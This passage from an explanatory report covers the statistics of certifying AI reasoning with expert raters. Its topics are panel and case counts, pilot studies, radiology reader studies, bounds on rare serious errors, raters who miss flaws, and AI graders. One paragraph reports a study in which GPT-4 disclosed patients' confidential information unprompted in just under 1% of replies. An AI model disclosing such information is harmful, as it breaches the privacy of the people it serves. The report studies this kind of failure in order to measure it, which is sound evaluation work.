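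*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, by members of the same group, kept track of who gave each rating. On safety ratings of chatbot conversations, this raised the best number of raters per item for absolute error from 40 to 100. On toxicity ratings, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, the total number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, but the best number of raters per item stayed at one. The extra ratings came from more batches, and so from more people. The nested design in the example gets its precision the same way, by using many raters overall and few on each case.

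*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for simple judgements. They found that, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two options, labelling new items can be a better use of a large budget than relabelling old ones.

Many raters per case would be the right choice for a certificate about the range of expert opinion, such as one claiming that most specialists would accept the AI model's reasoning on at least 90% of cases. One grade per case would not distinguish a case on which 60% of specialists would accept the reasoning from one on which 40% would. Even with ten raters, the estimated percentage for a single case would have a standard error of about 15 points.

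### Small panels

The multiplier of 1.645 assumes that the organisers know the standard error. In practice they estimate it from the grades, and a handful of raters says little about how much experts in general differ. When raters account for most of the error, the multiplier should come from the t distribution, which allows for this:

| Raters | Multiplier for a 5% risk | 95% range for the true rater variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
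|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.92 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.73 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

In the study with 500 cases and three raters, the standard error was 0.19. With a multiplier of 1.645, an AI model would need a measured average of 4.31 to pass. The correct multiplier for three raters is 2.92, which raises the required average to 4.54. An AI model that averaged 4.5 across 1,500 grades could therefore fail because only three people had graded it.

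The correction is much smaller for the design with 20 raters and 11 cases each. It lowers the chance that an AI model with a true average of 4.25 passes from 80% to about 78%, and adding one or two raters brings it back to 80%. Comparing two AI models would need about 12 raters, rather than the ten from the simpler calculation.

With the correction included, and 11 cases per rater, the required size depends strongly on how far the AI model is above the pass mark of 4.0:

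| True average | Raters | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 7 | 77 |
| 4.25 | 22 | 242 |
| 4.10 | about 125 | about 1,375 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required study size. If an AI model is only just good enough, proving it could cost more than improving the model. If a model's average grade is near the top of the scale, the variances must be smaller than in the example. Grades from 1 to 5 that average 4.8 can't have a total variance above 0.76, and the example assumes 1.20.

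### Pilot studies

Before the main study, the organisers need estimates of A, B and C, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate of B. If five raters in a pilot suggest that B is 0.10, the true value could be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.83. To keep the rater term at 0.005, the main study would need about 7 raters at the lower value and about 165 at the upper one. (This assumes that severities follow a normal distribution and that the pilot has enough cases to measure each rater's severity well, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

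Cases are less of a problem because a pilot can include more of them. With 30 cases, the same calculation gives a range of about 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate of A.

As a precaution, the organisers can plan for a B larger than the pilot's estimate. To be 80% confident of having allowed for enough variance, they should multiply the estimate by about 2.4 after a pilot with five raters, or by 1.7 after one with ten. In the example, they would plan for a B of 0.24 or 0.17 instead of 0.10. Keeping the rater term at 0.005 would then require 48 raters after the five-rater pilot, or 34 after the ten-rater pilot. Doubling the pilot panel can therefore save more experts in the main study than it adds to the pilot.

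A crossed pilot with ten raters and 30 cases takes 300 grades, which is more than the 220 in the nested main study. To avoid wasting those grades, the organisers could make the pilot the first stage of the main study, estimate the variances from it, and then decide how many raters and cases to add. They should base that decision only on how much the grades vary. If they also look at whether the AI model is passing, they may stop when the average happens to be high, which would raise the risk of wrongly certifying the model above 5%.

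### How radiology studies choose their sizes

Regulators of medical imaging already rely on the radiology design described earlier, called a multi-reader multi-case study. Several doctors read the same scans under two conditions, often with and without help from an AI system. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the conclusions should ideally extend to both the patients and the doctors who will use the product.

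The US Food and Drug Administration sets no minimum number of raters or cases. In its 2022 guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment*, which covers software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the agency asks companies to justify both numbers on statistical and clinical grounds. It also recommends that they choose readers (the people who interpret the scans) who represent the intended users, and report confidence intervals that account for variation between readers and between cases. All of this would apply directly to a certificate for AI reasoning.

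According to the guidance, the fully crossed design is the most powerful for a given number of cases. The advice to have one or two raters per case is consistent with this because it applies to a given amount of expert time. Scans with a confirmed diagnosis can be hard to obtain, while reading one may take only minutes. When obtaining a case takes that much more effort than grading it, the formula for k also gives many raters per case.

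Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 of these studies. The median study had six readers, and 69% had fewer than ten. The median numbers of patients were 48 with the disease and 38 without, and 92% of the studies were fully crossed. With the example's variances, six raters and 86 cases would give a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to show that an average of 4.25 exceeds 4.0.

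According to the review, using several readers helps because, once a radiologist has read 20 cases, a second radiologist reading the same 20 adds more information than the first reading another 20. The same is true in the example, where one rater with 20 cases gives a standard error of 0.39. Having that rater score another 20 cases reduces it to 0.36, while having a second rater score the original 20 reduces it to 0.30. If the second rater scores 20 new cases instead, it falls to 0.28.

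*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* shows how steeply the number of cases needed can rise when there are few readers. Its example compares two ways of displaying heart and chest scans to detect a tear in the aorta. The aim is to detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random patient with the disease as more suspicious than a random patient without it. Six readers would need 170 cases and five would need 213, so adding the sixth reader reduces the total number of readings. With three readers, 2,000 cases would not be enough. These numbers are rough because the inputs came from a study with only five radiologists.

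Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general. If a study can't include four, they suggest treating the readers as fixed and limiting the conclusion to those individuals.

Recent studies of AI in radiology are often larger than the median in the review:

- In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography*, 12 readers each read 100 cases.
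- In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists read 360 breast scans twice, with and without AI support, for a total of 12,960 readings.
- For a chest X-ray system described in RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, 24 clinicians evaluated 238 cases.
- In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers divided 480 prostate scans between them, with 30 scans each.

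With the example's variances, having 24 raters grade all 238 cases would take 5,712 grades and give a standard error of 0.08, while dividing 480 cases among 16 raters would take 480 grades and give a standard error of 0.09.

Radiology's minimum of four readers is too low for certifying an average, however, because radiology studies usually compare two conditions and so don't have to allow for the readers' severity. In the example, four raters would leave a standard error of at least 0.16, however many cases they rated. The multiplier for a panel that small is 2.35, so an AI model would have to score at least 4.37 to pass.

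## How many cases does it take to show that serious reasoning errors are rare?

An AI model can pass a good test of average quality and still make serious errors too often. Suppose its reasoning averages 4.30 in 98 cases out of 100 but contains a serious error, graded 1, in the other 2. Those errors lower its overall average by only 0.07, to 4.23. The model would still pass the study with 20 raters and 220 cases, which had a standard error of 0.10, about three times in four, even though the 220 cases would typically include four or five serious errors.

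The generalizability coefficient can't show that serious errors are rare either, because it measures only how well a study tells the models' average grades apart. A study could rank ten AI models almost perfectly by their average grades even if all ten made serious errors in 2% of cases.

A model can receive good ratings overall and still fail in rare cases. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tse and colleagues in which paediatricians reviewed GPT-4's replies to messages from teenage patients and their parents. Most replies were relevant and factually correct, but in just under 1% of cases GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for.

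A claim that serious reasoning errors are rare has to rest on a count. Raters decide whether the reasoning on each case contains a serious error, and the organisers use the count of cases with errors to work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### When raters find no errors

The usual standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of cases with an error and n is the number of cases. If raters find no errors in ten cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if ten cases were enough to prove that the AI model never fails.

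A better approach is to ask how bad the AI model could be and still produce a clean result. If its true error rate is p and the organisers draw cases independently, the chance that all n cases are clean is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of 100 clean cases is 37%, so 100 clean cases are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

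(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. It takes 299 cases with no serious errors to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups. If 30 of the 299 clean cases involve possible complications, the error rate on complications could still be as high as 9.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that using another confidence level only requires replacing 0.05 with a different number. Showing with 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 459 clean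 cases.

Small sets of impressive results prove little about rates. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) went through outside assessments of ten AI-written advances and identified no confirmed substantive error still standing in the main results. Even if those ten had been a random sample, they would show only that the error rate was below 26%. (Cases also have to be unrelated for the rule to hold, so five variants of one scenario count for fewer than five.)

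### When raters find one

A single serious error in 299 cases raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, so the claim fails. Organisers who want to allow for one error need a larger study from the start. With one error allowed in n cases, the chance of passing at a true error rate of p is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1). When p is 1%, this chance falls to 5% at 473 cases.

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed for "below 1%" | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
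|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The study that allows no serious errors needs the fewest cases, but it would fail a quarter of AI models whose true error rate is one tenth of the claimed maximum. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% also deserves the certificate, but it would usually fail all three studies.

The organisers have to choose a row before they see any results. If they planned for 299 cases but were willing to extend the study to 473 after finding one error, an AI model with a true error rate of 1% would have a 7.6% chance of getting the certificate instead of 5%.

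### Raters who miss errors

These numbers hold only if raters notice every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and the same question applies to raters looking for errors in AI reasoning.

A rater's *sensitivity* is the share of serious errors she notices. If her sensitivity is s, she flags an error in a share s × p of cases, so the number of clean cases, n, has to satisfy (1 − sp)^n = 0.05. The upper bound on the error rate is then roughly 3/(sn). With a sensitivity of 60%, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 498 clean cases, and 299 clean cases would show only that it is below 1.7%.

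A second rater helps if a flag from either one counts. Two raters who each miss 40% of errors independently will both miss 16%, so together they notice 84%:

| Claimed rate | Perfect rater | One rater, 60% sensitivity | Two independent raters, either flag counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 99 | 70 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 498 | 356 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 3,565 |

For the 1% claim, using the second rater requires 142 fewer cases but 214 more grades. That saves time overall if preparing a case takes more than about one and a half times as long as grading it once.

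Requiring both raters to flag an error would be a mistake, because they would both notice the same error only 36% of the time, and the 1% claim would then need 831 clean cases. Majority votes and averaged grades have a similar weakness, since they can discard the judgment of the one rater who saw the problem.

### False alarms

Counting every flag will include some false alarms, because raters also object to sound reasoning. A rater's *specificity* is the share of sound cases she passes. At 98% specificity, one rater will raise about 6 false alarms in 300 sound cases, and two raters will raise about 12 between them. A flawless AI model would have about a 1 in 430 chance of receiving no flags from one such rater across 300 cases.

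The remedy is to have other experts confirm each flag before it counts as an error. This takes little work, since there are only a dozen or so flags. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors an AI judge flagged in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and overturned three, where the judge had wrongly objected to a missing case.

Adjudicators can also overturn correct flags. If they dismiss 10% of the genuine errors that two raters flag, the combined sensitivity falls from 84% to about 76%, and the 1% claim needs 395 cases instead of 356. Adjudicators shouldn't know how many errors the certificate allows, since the verdict may depend on a single flag. They can't catch an error that nobody flagged unless the organisers also send them a sample of unflagged cases.

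Raters also need a workable line between serious and minor errors. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written proofs of research problems. A gap counted as minor if the referee was so confident a competent mathematician could fix it that they saw no need to check the fix. In medicine, an error might count as minor if a doctor following the reasoning would notice and correct it before it affected the patient.

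### Errors that every rater misses

The 84% figure for two raters assumes that they miss errors independently. Suppose half of the serious errors are obvious, and each rater notices 95% of them, while the other half are subtle, and each rater notices 25%. Each rater still notices 60% of errors overall, but both raters miss 56% of the subtle ones. Together they notice only 72% of all errors, and the 1% claim needs 417 clean cases. If all raters catch the same 60% of errors and always miss the other 40%, adding raters does not help.

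*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that twelve rounds of checks by several AI models found nothing wrong in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, before another AI tool found an error. If each check had an independent 60% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it about once in 60,000 times. The example is selected, since people seldom write about errors that the first check caught, but it still looks very unlikely that the checks were independent.

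Human experts may overlap less. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first reviewer's points, which suggests that another expert often adds something new. But many of the criticisms weren't about serious errors, and a reviewer may notice a problem without writing it down.

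Raters are likely to miss the same omissions, because they have to think of what isn't there. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the remaining errors by deleting information. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may also be especially hard for clinicians to spot.

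Organisers can cause raters to miss the same errors by giving them all the same misleading help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Raters on a certification panel should therefore give their first verdict before they see any AI commentary.

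### How many errors do experts notice?

The most useful measurements come from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*. They collected AI-written answers with known errors in several fields and tested how well experts could tell flawed material from sound:

| Material | Who judged it | Flawed items flagged | Sound items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 44% of 160 | 92% of 62 |
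| Sentences in legal arguments | One attorney | 82% of 196 | 96% of 223 |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | Majority of three clinicians | 90% of 39 | 92% of 129 |
| Computer programs | Programmers | 98% of 317 | 99% of 316 |

If raters catch 44% of errors, the 1% claim would need 680 clean cases. The medical questions were unusually hard, and the clinicians didn't have the answer key, although they could search online and typically spent 29 minutes on each question. On the other hand, Recchia and colleagues left out 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians had reached the official answer. The official answer may have been wrong on some of these questions, but on others both clinicians probably missed an error, so 44% could be too high.

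The legal and surgical figures look better than they should for a similar reason. They cover only sentences on which the original reviewers agreed, not the debatable ones. In the full surgical set, two reviewers both flagged 598 sentences, and just one of the two flagged another 479. If every flag was correct and the reviewers worked independently and were equally good at spotting flaws, each must have caught about 71% of the flawed sentences. That estimate would be too high if they tended to miss the same sentences, and too low if some of their flags were wrong.

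Explanations of code were harder to judge than programs, which programmers can check by looking for an input that makes the code fail. An expert named the same flaw as the reference annotation 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict about a program, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Some of the difference may arise because an explanation can have several flaws, and the expert may name a different one from the reference. But certifying reasoning requires catching faulty arguments for right answers, and experts seem to do worst on these.

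Experts also have some trouble telling planted errors from correct scores in AI-written evaluations. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 people with teaching experience an AI system's scores and comments on teaching videos, after changing 26 of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew the system could be wrong and rated how far they agreed with each score. Given a random planted error and a random correct score, their ratings would pick out the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dong and colleagues had removed errors that viewers couldn't verify from the video, so the remaining ones should have been relatively easy to catch.

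Doctors often missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors, according to Epocrates. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. These doctors were answering messages, though, and raters whose only job is to look for errors would probably find more.

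How often judges catch flawed mathematical proofs can only be estimated indirectly. Assuming again that judges miss errors independently, and that every disagreement in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues arose because one judge overlooked an error, each judge caught about 91% of flawed proofs.

The First Proof referees worked on harder material, but nobody planted errors in it, so their miss rate is unknown. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later merged the reports on 16 of those proofs into a list of 24 distinct errors. Abouzaid and colleagues published every report, so someone could count how many referees found each error and use the overlap to estimate the miss rate.

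None of these experiments matches certification closely, because errors were common in all of them. Raters who expect 1 error in 100 cases may read less critically. The medical data from Recchia and colleagues provide a hint of this. Partway through, the researchers told clinicians that the AI model got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician then agreed with the AI model less often (58% of the time instead of 69%) and with the answer key more often. The other clinicians didn't change, and the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, so the effect is uncertain.

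Organisers can measure their own raters' sensitivity by planting known errors among the real cases and excluding these from the error count. They should plant many errors, including omissions and correct answers with bad reasoning. If the panel finds 30 of 50 planted errors, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% lower limit is about 47%. Planning for that lower limit raises the number of clean cases needed for the 1% claim from 498 to about 640.

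Specificity is harder to measure because it requires cases known to be sound, and even expert-written material can contain errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a report that a review of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI models, found errors in 42% of its 350 problems.

### Deliberately hard cases

Organisers may want to include more hard cases, since errors are more common on them. In the diabetes specification, possible complications made up 10% of visits. Suppose an AI model makes serious errors on 5% of those visits and 0.1% of all others, for an overall rate of 0.59%. A random sample of 300 visits would contain about two serious errors, while 300 complication visits would contain about 15. The second sample is much better for learning how the AI model fails.

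A study that oversamples complication visits needs weights to estimate the error rate in ordinary use. With 200 complication visits and 100 others, it would find errors in about 3.4% of cases, nearly six times the true rate. Weighting the error rate for complication visits by 0.10 and the rate for other visits by 0.90, to match their shares of ordinary use, corrects this, as it does for average grades.

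Showing that serious reasoning errors are rare requires knowing how the researchers chose each case. Recchia and colleagues chose their medical questions so that an older GPT-4 model would get 80% of them wrong. Readers can't tell from that figure how often the model fails on typical exam questions unless they also know how many questions the researchers passed over to find the difficult ones.

Finding no errors in a sample weighted toward hard cases can also prove less than finding none in a random sample of the same size. If raters with perfect sensitivity find no errors in the 200 complication visits and 100 others, the error rate on other visits could still be almost 3%. Those visits make up 90% of use, so the overall rate could be as high as 2.7%, compared with 1% after 300 clean cases drawn at random. The bound falls to 1% if other visits are assumed to be no more error-prone than complications,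 and to about 0.4% if they are assumed to be at most a fifth as error-prone. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but AI models sometimes fail on cases that people find easy, so the certificate should state which assumption it relies on.

### Rates too low for expert grading

A bound of 1% may be far too loose for an AI model whose errors could do great harm. If the model handled a million cases a year, a 1% bound would allow 10,000 serious errors, and a 0.1% bound would allow 1,000. To support a bound of one in a million, a rater with 60% sensitivity would have to grade about 5 million cases and find no errors. At 15 to 20 minutes a case, that would take one person roughly 700 to 900 working years. Expert grading can realistically support a bound of 1%, and perhaps 0.1% with a very large budget. Screening by AI graders might lower the bound somewhat further, if they don't miss the same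 errors as the experts.

Some people would reject even a very low error rate. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, one of which contains an error. It argues that even at 99.99% accuracy, mathematicians would still have to check every paper because they couldn't tell which ones were wrong, and that they would be better off with ten papers a year whose proofs a computer had verified. The argument is strong in mathematics, where later results build on earlier ones and computers can check proofs. It is weaker in medicine, which already relies on tests with known error rates and has no equivalent of a proof checker.

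When the tolerable rate is very low, the organisers need evidence beyond the grades, such as evidence that a safeguard catches errors before they cause harm. If an AI model makes serious errors in 1% of cases and a safeguard stops 99% of them, only 1 case in 10,000 leads to harm. But to show with 95% confidence that the safeguard stops more than 99% of serious errors, the organisers must test it on 299 serious errors representative of those the AI model makes, and it must stop every one. Collecting those errors will take a long time if the AI model rarely makes them.

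## Can AI graders reduce the number of experts needed?

AI models can grade answers far more cheaply than experts can, and organisers can use them in two ways. They can add AI models to the panel as extra raters, or they can have an AI model grade many cases and correct its grades using expert grades on a smaller number. The second method is better justified because expert grades still determine the final average.

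### Correcting AI grades with expert grades

Suppose an AI grader gives an AI model's reasoning an average grade of 4.3 over 2,000 cases. Experts grade a random 100 of those cases, and the AI grader's grades for them average 0.2 higher than the experts' grades. Subtracting 0.2 gives a corrected average of 4.1. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It removes the AI grader's bias, however large, provided the organisers choose the 100 cases at random.

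Let σ² be the variance of expert grades across cases, and ρ the correlation between AI grades and expert grades. If the AI system grades N cases and experts also grade n of them, the corrected average has

Error variance = σ² × ( (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N )

If AI grades have a correlation of ρ with expert grades, they account for a share ρ² of the variation in expert grades. The sampling error from that share shrinks as the total number of cases, N, grows, while the error from the rest shrinks only as experts grade more cases, n. When N is very large, using the AI grades therefore reduces the error variance from σ²/n to about (1 − ρ²)σ²/n. Experts then need to grade only 1 − ρ² times as many cases for the same precision, which is 51% at a correlation of 0.7 and 19% at 0.9.

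Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses an equivalent formula to choose study sizes. This table shows how many cases experts would have to grade to match the precision of 200 cases graded by experts alone:

| Correlation | AI system grades 400 cases | AI system grades 2,000 cases | Unlimited AI grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 191 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 154 | 150 |
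| 0.7 | 136 | 108 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 42 | 38 |

The formula assumes that the organisers give the AI grades the right weight, a refinement introduced in *PPI++* (2023). A weight of 1 applies the full correction described above, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI grades. If AI and expert grades vary equally and their correlation is 0.7, always using a weight of 1 would require 60% as many expert-graded cases as having no AI grader, instead of 51% with the right weight. Below a correlation of 0.5, it would require more expert-graded cases than having no AI grader.

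Organisers need a pilot to estimate the correlation, and a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If 30 cases give a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.85, so experts might have to grade anywhere from 28% to 79% of the usual number of cases. *No Free Lunch* (2025) identifies a related problem that arises when organisers choose the weight using the same expert grades that go into the average. A common formula for the error then always gives a smaller value than the formula for expert grades alone, so there would appear to be a saving even if the AI grades were random.

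For a ranking claim, how much an AI grader reduces the expert grading needed depends on how well the difference between its grades for two models' answers correlates with the difference between the expert grades, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). An AI grader that gives low grades on hard cases, as experts do, may still be unable to tell which of two answers to the same case is better. It would then help estimate each model's average grade but would not help compare the models.

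### How high can the correlation be?

Disagreement among experts limits how closely an AI grader's scores can correlate with theirs. In the running example, the case variance A is 0.50 and the residual variance C is 0.60. An AI grader that perfectly predicted experts' average grade for each answer would account for all of A but none of C. Leaving rater severity aside, its correlation with single expert grades would be √(0.50/1.10), or 0.67, and experts would still have to grade 55% as many cases as they would without it. A correlation of 0.9 is possible only where experts nearly agree, as the two physicians with a marking key did in the Polish–English study.

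In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Their grades had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human grades. At those correlations, graders using AI would still need to grade 69% to 78% as many essays by hand as they would without it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.4, which is a correlation of about 0.63. At that level, adding AI grades gives about the same precision as making the human-graded sample roughly one and a half times as large.

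### How many experts remain?

The formula above leaves out the rater term, B/n_r, which AI grades do not reduce. The correction shifts the AI grades towards those of the particular experts on the panel. If those experts are 0.3 too lenient, the corrected average will be 0.3 too high, however many AI grades are used. In the running example, a panel of three experts would still leave a standard error of at least 0.18.

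That example needed 20 experts and 220 grades for a standard error of 0.10. With unlimited AI grades and a correlation of 0.6, the number of expert grades would fall to 141, so each expert would grade about 7 cases instead of 11. Alternatively, the organisers could reach the same precision with 15 experts grading about 14 cases each. Ten experts could not reach it however many cases they graded, because differences between raters alone would account for all the permitted error.

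Writing the large pool of cases also takes time. Going from 220 expert grades to 141 saves about 26 hours at 20 minutes a grade. If a case takes an hour to write, that is enough time for only 26 more, and the method needs hundreds or thousands. The method therefore makes most sense where cases already exist, for example in records of real use.

### Which cases should experts grade?

Experts can spend more of their time on the kinds of case where the AI grader is least reliable. In an example from Kim, there are 500 cases of each of two kinds, and the AI grades explain 80% of the variance in expert grades on one kind and 30% on the other. Experts need to grade at least 94 cases, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, compared with 101 if both kinds are sampled equally. The reduction is small, but the weaker results on one kind of case might matter a good deal for a certificate.

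Human judgement is a poor guide to which cases AI graders find difficult. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 fairly small AI models with eight people who had graded the same 1,600 news summaries. They fitted a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, to each group's grades separately. The resulting estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37 between the two groups, and at 0.69 between the three expert raters and the seven larger AI models. As a sign that a summary was hard to judge, they also measured how far its grades on each criterion strayed from the Rasch model's predictions. This measure correlated at only 0.09 between people and AI models, and no higher between the experts and the larger models.

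The AI models had the most trouble judging factual consistency, which means whether a summary says only what the article supports. By this measure of difficulty, 75% of the summaries were hard for the AI models to judge on consistency, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was easier for the AI models than for people, with 35% of summaries hard for the models and 57% hard for people. Larger AI models may do better, but it would be sensible to start by reserving more expert time for checking facts.

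### AI systems as extra raters

Adding AI raters to a human panel can raise its reliability. In the study of Chinese essays mentioned earlier, Song, Lee and Jiao had two trained people and seven AI models grade 120 essays by 30 students. The human raters were more reliable overall than the AI models, which did better on stories than on email replies. Scores that combined human and AI grades were more reliable than scores from either alone.

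However, if the certificate is about what specialists would think, seven AI models are not a sample of specialists, and a mixed panel's combined score estimates the opinion of a mixture of people and AI systems. The human raters in the Chinese study also tended to give higher grades than the AI models, so adding AI raters would have lowered the average as well as making it more stable.

AI raters can differ greatly in severity. On Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient AI models were 219 points apart, although they correlated almost equally with human grades. Across the study, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among AI models as among trained human raters. A claim about an average score that rested on one AI rater could pass or fail depending on which model the organisers picked.

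The AI rater can also change or become unavailable. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of models from the same provider, and how severely they graded shifted in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. One provider withdrew access to a model partway through the study. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and calibrating on 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Having the same model grade an essay repeatedly made its grade more stable but no more accurate.

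Several of the hypotheses that Sunkavalli registered in advance failed. Correcting for severity did not reliably change which AI models agreed best with people. A planned comparison suggested that AI raters showed at least as much halo as trained people, but a closer check on the same scoring system found no credible excess in the AI raters. Asking the AI raters to score each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

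In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) also found that AI models and people can rank comments similarly while applying different standards. Nine AI models rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, and their ranking of the comments had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from thousands of human ratings. But the models needed much stronger evidence than people did before they said that a comment dehumanised someone or called for violence. The models agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76) even though the five answer options for that question did not work as an ordered scale, so measuring their agreement would not have revealed the problem.

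AI raters can also give almost the same scores each time and still disagree with experts. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four AI models score medical students' summaries of patient cases, a common exercise in clinical reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly identical scores in five runs, with an ICC of at least 0.99. With the best instructions, its scores matched the experts' consensus 71% of the time, and the highest figure for any model was 77%.

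### Where AI raters disagree

Messing broke down the variation among AI raters in more detail. Three AI models judged whether 141 replies to risky requests were safe, using five wordings of the instructions and three randomness settings, with eight repeats of each combination. The 50,760 judgements cost about $12.

The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance. The AI judges agreed that about 94% of the replies were safe but disagreed about which of the others were unsafe. The wording of the instructions and the randomness setting each contributed less than 5%, though an AI model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases, so instructions written by different people might matter more. When Messing used three leading commercial models as judges, the interaction rose to 60.6%, so weak judges do not explain it.

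These components suggest that an organiser should spend money on more items and more judges before rewording the instructions. Doubling the items would reduce the error variance by 39%, while using one judge instead of three would raise it by 106%. The exact shares depend on the scale of the analysis. In a statistical model better suited to yes-or-no answers, the interaction's share was 87%, though the components ranked in much the same order.

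Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the target value only 80% of the time on the safety task and 49% on a task about political ideology. Intervals that included all the measured sources of variation contained it 93% of the time on both. The ordinary intervals contain the target less often as items are added because they leave out the rater term B/n_r, where the raters are AI models. The large interaction between item and judge averages out over more items, so it doesn't explain this decline.

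Averaging over several AI raters helps somewhat. On another task, nine people judged which country each of 50 texts favoured. A single combination of AI model, prompt wording and randomness setting matched the human majority 76% of the time on average, while an average over AI models and randomness settings matched it 80%. Messing points out that averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the AI raters share.

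### An AI jury for hospital diagnoses

The best evidence for AI raters of reasoning comes from a study at a South African hospital, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026). Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 patient records and agreed on a diagnosis and the reasoning for each. They also scored one AI model's answer to each case from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, reasoning and safety. A jury of three AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored answers from ten AI models against the specialists' diagnoses and reasoning, in more than 10,000 evaluations.

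A second panel of specialists rescored 30 of the answers to show how much human panels differ. The jury matched the original panels' scores more closely than the second panel did. This matters because organisers would otherwise pay for a second human panel. Specialists would have needed at least 2,500 hours to complete 10,000 evaluations at 15 to 20 minutes each.

But a comparison on 30 cases is rough, and the second panel, like the jury, worked without the patient records that the original panels had seen. Bassett and colleagues also calibrated the jury to the original panels' scores but did not calibrate the second panel. The jury reduced the time experts spent grading, but specialists still had to think through all 300 cases to write the reference diagnoses and reasoning it relied on.

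### Correlated errors

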